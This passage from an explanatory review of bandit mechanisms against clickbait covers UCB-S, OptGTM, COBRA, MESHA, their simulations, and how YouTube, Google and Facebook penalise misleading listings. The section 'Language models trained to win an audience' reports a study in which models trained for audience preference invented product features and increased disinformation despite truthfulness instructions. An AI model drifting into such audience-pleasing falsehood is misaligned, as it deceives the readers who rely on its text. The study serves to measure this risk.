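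The platform also has to know its own utility function. Suppose that λ is really 5 but the platform believes it is 1. Its formula then sets a target click-rate of 1.5 times the item's value, capped at 1. For the item worth 0.8, the target becomes 1, so UCB-S allows full clickbait. After about 1,500 showings, it would also remove a provider whose click-rate is 0.88, the rate that is actually best for the platform, because that rate falls too far below the target. The platform could not detect the mistake from its data on clicks and rewards.

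Public commitment matters because removal also hurts the platform. If the platform removes the best provider for a click-rate of 1 and replaces it with a runner-up worth 0.7, it loses at least 3,700 over the remaining 43,400 rounds. A manager who saw these figures would want to forgive the provider, and providers who expected forgiveness would have no reason to avoid clickbait.

Permanent removal also requires that providers cannot return under new accounts. In the example, a provider that opened a new account after each removal could use about eight accounts, each with a click-rate of 1, and collect a click in every round. Each new account would start with no history, and UCB-S treats unknown items optimistically.

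The model's platform shows one item at a time, and every user is equally likely to click on it. The researchers say their methods carry over directly to a page of several items if users decide about each one independently. They leave for future work the harder cases where items compete for a single click or click rates vary from user to user.

### Later mechanisms

Four later designs relax some of these assumptions, but each addresses a form of manipulation other than clickbait. The closest is the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM), which Buening and colleagues propose in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*. In that setting, providers misreport their items' features and can change their reports in every round. OptGTM compares a cautious estimate of the total reward expected from a provider's reports with a generous estimate of the total reward the provider delivered. If the cautious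 estimate is still larger, OptGTM removes the provider permanently. It keeps separate estimates for each provider, so one provider's lies can't trigger the removal of another.

With K providers, T rounds and d features per item, honesty is an approximate equilibrium under OptGTM, because a provider can gain at most on the order of d√(KT) showings by lying, ignoring logarithms. If everyone is honest, regret is of the same order. The regret bound that covers every equilibrium is larger by a factor of K², which is 100 with ten providers, although the researchers suspect that a better proof could remove this factor. They also assume that providers never make their items look worse than they are. They give an example in which, without this assumption, a provider that occasionally under-reports can pass for the best choice in every round when it is the best in only half of them.

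Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that, when rewards are noisy, no mechanism of this kind can make exact honesty an equilibrium and also keep regret low. In their work on UCB-S, they had asked whether some mechanism could make desirable behaviour a dominant strategy, meaning a provider's best choice whatever the others do. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025) achieve this in another setting by paying for such behaviour, in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*. Their arms keep part of the reward they generate, and can hide a success but not invent one.

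The algorithm plays the arms in turn, drops those that are clearly worse, and pays bonuses at the end. The winning arm's bonus is roughly the difference between its average report and the runner-up's, multiplied by the number of times it was played. With arms worth 0.8 and 0.7 over 50,000 rounds, an honest winner passes on about 40,000 in reward and receives a bonus of about 5,000. This leaves the algorithm with about 35,000, as if it had played the second-best arm throughout. Measured against the second-best arm, its regret is of order √(KT log T), including the bonuses. UCB-S has no such payments, so whether it gives arms a dominant strategy remains open.

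*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also addresses misreported features, but without payments. It judges each provider's reports using an estimate built only from the other providers' data, so a provider can't distort the standard applied to it. When all providers are honest, regret is of order d√T and, unlike OptGTM's, doesn't depend on the number of providers.

The standard depends on the other providers' reports, so every estimate is biased if several providers exaggerate. The guarantee for all equilibria therefore needs the extra assumption that the platform's optimistic estimates stay high enough despite this bias. It also assumes that providers do not collude. Verma and colleagues report lower regret than OptGTM in simulations, but the simulated providers exaggerated by random amounts of 10 to 20% and did not adjust their reports to the algorithm.

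Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, criticize the assumptions behind both designs. They argue that OptGTM's proof assumes that providers' reports are consistent with the rewards they deliver, in which case every provider passes the check automatically. Their own analysis allows a limited discrepancy between the two. MESHA instead aims to make one good final choice, as when a firm interviews applicants and hires one. In each round, it interviews all remaining applicants equally often, removes those whose claims exceed their performance, and keeps the better half of the rest.

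Testing all applicants equally guards against coordinated reports. Some efficient algorithms use the reported features to decide whom to test, and Li and Zhong show that weak applicants can coordinate their reports so that such an algorithm never tests the best applicant. Checking whether claims match performance doesn't prevent this, because the weak applicants' claims do match. Equal testing would cause large losses for a recommendation platform, which loses value each time it shows a weak item.

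Li and Zhong prove that, in equilibrium, the probability of a bad choice under their method, MESHA, falls exponentially with the number of interviews, but the theorem applies only when the tolerated error is large enough relative to that number. With eight applicants, three features and a tolerance of 0.1, their condition requires about 1.4 billion interviews. In simulations with the same numbers of applicants and features, MESHA failed to find the best applicant in 18.8% of runs with 60 interviews and in 5.6% with 800. MESHA performs far better than its guarantee, and Li and Zhong leave open how much of the extra penalty in their bound is unavoidable.

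## Simulations and evidence from real platforms

The guarantees for UCB-S assume that providers reach a Nash equilibrium. Kleine Buening and colleagues drop this assumption in their simulations and let each provider adjust its click-rate by trial and error. The simulated providers need no information about their competitors or the algorithm, so the threat of removal can influence them only through the clicks they gain or lose.

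### Providers that learn by trial and error

The simulation has four providers, whose items are worth 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675. The platform has the utility function of the running example with λ = 5, so the desired click-rates are 0.825, 0.7975, 0.77 and 0.7425. All four providers start with a click-rate of 1. After each epoch of 50,000 rounds, every provider estimates whether a slightly higher or lower click-rate would bring more clicks and moves a step in that direction, a method called gradient ascent. The simulation lasts 20 epochs, and the published results are averages over ten repetitions.

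Under the ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), all four providers' click-rates stay close to 1 and the platform's regret stays high. Under UCB-S, the best provider settles near its desired click-rate. The other three stay further above theirs, and the excess grows with the value gap, in line with Theorem 5.2. The platform's regret starts higher under UCB-S than under UCB, then falls well below it. Starting the providers at click-rates of 0 or 0.5 gives similar results.

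UCB-S starts badly because it picks among the providers at random once it has removed them all. The paper only plots the regret, but its formulas give rough numbers if the observed averages are exact. UCB-S would remove the last of the four providers after about 8,700 rounds. For the remaining 41,300 rounds of the first epoch, it would show four misleading listings equally often and lose an average of 0.295 per round. Showing only the best of them would lose 0.153 per round. The regret of UCB-S in the first epoch would be about 14,500. UCB's regret would be about 9,800 if it ranks items by post-click value, because it would show the best item in about 70% of rounds.

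The best provider gets about 13,400 clicks in that first epoch. If it lowered its click-rate to about 0.87 while the others stayed at 1, it would outlast them all and collect about 38,800 clicks. The next table, calculated in the same way, shows each provider's position once the others have also adapted.

| Post-click value | Desired click-rate | Highest click-rate that avoids removal | Clicks at that rate | Clicks at a click-rate of 1 |
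|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.88 | 30,600 | 3,100 |
| 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.90 | 8,100 | 2,300 |
| 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.93 | 3,700 | 1,800 |
| 0.675 | 0.743 | 0.95 | 2,100 | 1,400 |

The best provider would lose about 90% of its clicks by going back to a click-rate of 1, while the weakest would lose only about a third. If all four providers stayed at the highest safe rates, the platform would lose about 2,900 per epoch, a fifth of its loss at the start.

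The simulation shows that UCB-S can restrain providers who have not worked out an equilibrium in advance. However, every provider becomes active again at the start of each epoch, so a provider can learn from its own removal. If removal were permanent, a provider that found the limit by crossing it could not use what it learned. The simulation also includes no real users or platform data. Each click is a random draw with a fixed probability, the four items are close in value, and the only comparison is with UCB.

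Buening and colleagues ran a similar simulation of OptGTM, their mechanism against misreported features, but started with honest providers. Five providers each described an item by five features and could revise the description after each of 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds. The comparison algorithm, LinUCB, which treats descriptions as accurate, did better at first because OptGTM has to learn about each provider separately. By the last epoch, LinUCB did almost as badly as random choice, while OptGTM's regret had changed little. Providers still misreported features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on which items it chose.

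### Language models trained to win an audience

Providers in the simulations choose a number rather than writing text as real providers do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write text that an audience prefers, then checked whether the text had become less truthful.

The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items, and the model wrote competing versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

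They did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested both on 1,024 new items per task. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o compared each text with its source and flagged problems, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of this method. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

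| Task and type of problem | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
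| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model advertised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case whose product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased for both models.

Disinformation in Qwen's posts had the largest relative increase, 189%, but more than 95% of those posts were still unflagged. The link between popularity and falsehood was also inconsistent. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more popular. El and Zou tested only one of the gains in popularity with human participants, who also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

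The simulated audience judges the text alone and never receives the watch case, so the training rewards something close to clicks. The results support the click-bandit's assumption that competition for clicks leads to overselling, and show this can happen without anyone choosing to deceive. The experiment had no platform that penalized false claims, so it doesn't test whether a threat of removal would have prevented them.

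### What platforms measure after a click

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested UCB-S only in simulation, and it has no known deployments or field tests. But real platforms measure what happens after a click and penalize misleading listings, so their practices are relevant to the model's assumptions.

YouTube lets creators test up to three titles or thumbnails for a video. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, different viewers see different versions at the same time, for up to two weeks, and the version with the highest watch time becomes the default. YouTube chose watch time because it reflects both how many viewers click and how long they stay. YouTube reported in 2025 that creators had used the thumbnail test more than 15 million times since its launch in 2023. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the company extended the tests to titles in December 2025.

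The tests support the model's assumptions that a platform can observe something about an item's value after a click and that providers tune their listings to get more traffic. They conflict with the assumption that a provider writes its listing once and keeps it for the whole run. Creators who compare versions and keep the better one behave more like the providers in the simulation, who adjust their listings in steps.

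The tests also give some reason to doubt the assumption that post-click value is fixed. Watch time per showing is the click-rate times the average watch time per click, the same form as u = sμ. If a video's watch time per click never changed, the title with the most clicks would always win, and YouTube could count clicks instead.

A misleading title attracts viewers who soon leave. Suppose 5% of viewers click on an accurate title and watch for 6 minutes on average, while 8% click on a sensational one and watch for 3 minutes. Although it gets fewer clicks, the accurate title brings 18 seconds of watch time per showing, compared with 14.4 for the sensational one.

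If post-click value falls in this way on other platforms, clickbait may be easier to deter than the model implies. Under UCB-S, a misleading listing would lower the item's measured value, which would lower both its ranking and the highest click-rate it could have without being removed. The paper's guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that post-click value is independent of click-rate.

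Watch time is still only a proxy for what viewers get from a video. A creator can increase it by delaying the moment the title promised, which makes the video worse. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, 2024) concludes that platforms need to consider creators' incentives when evaluating what to optimize. YouTube says that click-through rate is among the factors that lead it to show a video more often. It also lets creators override a test's result, so a creator can keep a title that loses on watch time if it serves some other purpose.

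### Demotion and removal

Platforms also act against clickbait directly, but they publish little about the results. In February 2026, Google (2026) changed Discover, its personalized feed of articles, partly to reduce "sensational content and clickbait". Search Engine Land reported that the change first applied only to English-language users in the United States. Google said people in its tests found the new version more useful and worthwhile, but the announcement gave no figures. It also set no threshold for clickbait, whereas UCB-S depends on providers knowing the rule before they write their listings.

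YouTube (2024) announced stricter enforcement against videos that don't deliver what their title or thumbnail promises, especially videos about news. One of its examples is a video titled "the president resigned!" that never discusses a resignation. The policy began in India, and in January 2025 YouTube said more countries would follow within months. At first, the company removed offending videos without issuing a strike, a formal penalty against the channel. Neither announcement includes data on whether clickbait declined.

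Unlike UCB-S, YouTube compares the title with the video under this policy, so it can act against a false promise without first collecting thousands of clicks. But the policy targets blatant cases, while UCB-S also acts against more moderate overselling. The penalty is also milder, because a creator who loses one video keeps the channel and its other videos, whereas a provider in the model loses its only item. YouTube's threat is more credible than the same threat in a model with four items, because YouTube has so many videos that it loses little by removing one.

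YouTube can also terminate a whole channel. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the owner may not then use or create any other channel, or use somebody else's to get around the ban. YouTube may terminate the accounts of people who evade the rule and reclaim the revenue. The model assumes that removed providers can't come back. YouTube tries to keep them out, but its written policy doesn't show how many return.

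Even official bans are no longer always permanent. In a pilot programme, YouTube lets some terminated creators request a new channel at least a year after termination. UCB-S bans permanently, but a temporary ban may be enough to deter clickbait.

In the earlier example of an item worth 0.8, a provider with a click-rate of 1 gets about 6,600 clicks before removal. If it could return with a clean record 700 rounds later and do the same again, it would average about 0.90 clicks per round, less than the 0.92 it could get by staying just within the limit. Similar calculations for other click-rates suggest that a 700-round ban would make any overselling beyond the limit unprofitable.

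Such a short ban would also be easier for the platform to carry out. If the platform replaced the provider with a runner-up worth 0.7, it would lose about 60 units of utility over a 700-round ban, compared with at least 3,700 if the ban lasted for the rest of the run. These calculations assume that detection is certain and that the provider compares long-run averages, and the paper contains no proofs about temporary removal.

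Facebook's 2016 penalties also ended if a publisher stopped posting clickbait, Poynter (2016) reported. Staff classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information or exaggerated, and used them to train a classifier. If many of a publisher's links scored high for clickbait, Facebook showed all of that publisher's links lower in users' feeds. A Facebook representative said the company was "trying to change the incentives", according to Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'*.

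Fortune (2016) counted this as Facebook's fourth or fifth attempt to reduce clickbait in two years. Some earlier attempts had used reading time. A later change again relied partly on lists of common clickbait phrases, according to Nieman Lab. Publishers can avoid the listed phrases and still write misleading headlines, whereas UCB-S uses the outcomes of clicks, so it doesn't depend on particular wording.

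The Facebook posts of 37 German newspapers from 2013 to mid-2017 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. An automated classifier labelled about 5% of the posts as clickbait in 2013. Facebook's first change, in 2014, did not alter the trend, and the share reached about 7% towards the end of 2016. After the 2016 change the share began to fall, but it stayed higher than before the 2014 change. The new rules applied to all 37 newspapers at the same time, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

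The newspapers also responded to their audiences, posting slightly more clickbait after months in which it had attracted more likes and shares. However, likes and shares rose only until clickbait made up roughly a fifth of a newspaper's posts, then fell. Readers may tire of publishers that disappoint them, which would give those publishers a reason to limit clickbait even without a penalty. The click-bandit leaves out this effect, because its users are just as likely to click on a misleading listing no matter how often they have clicked on one before.
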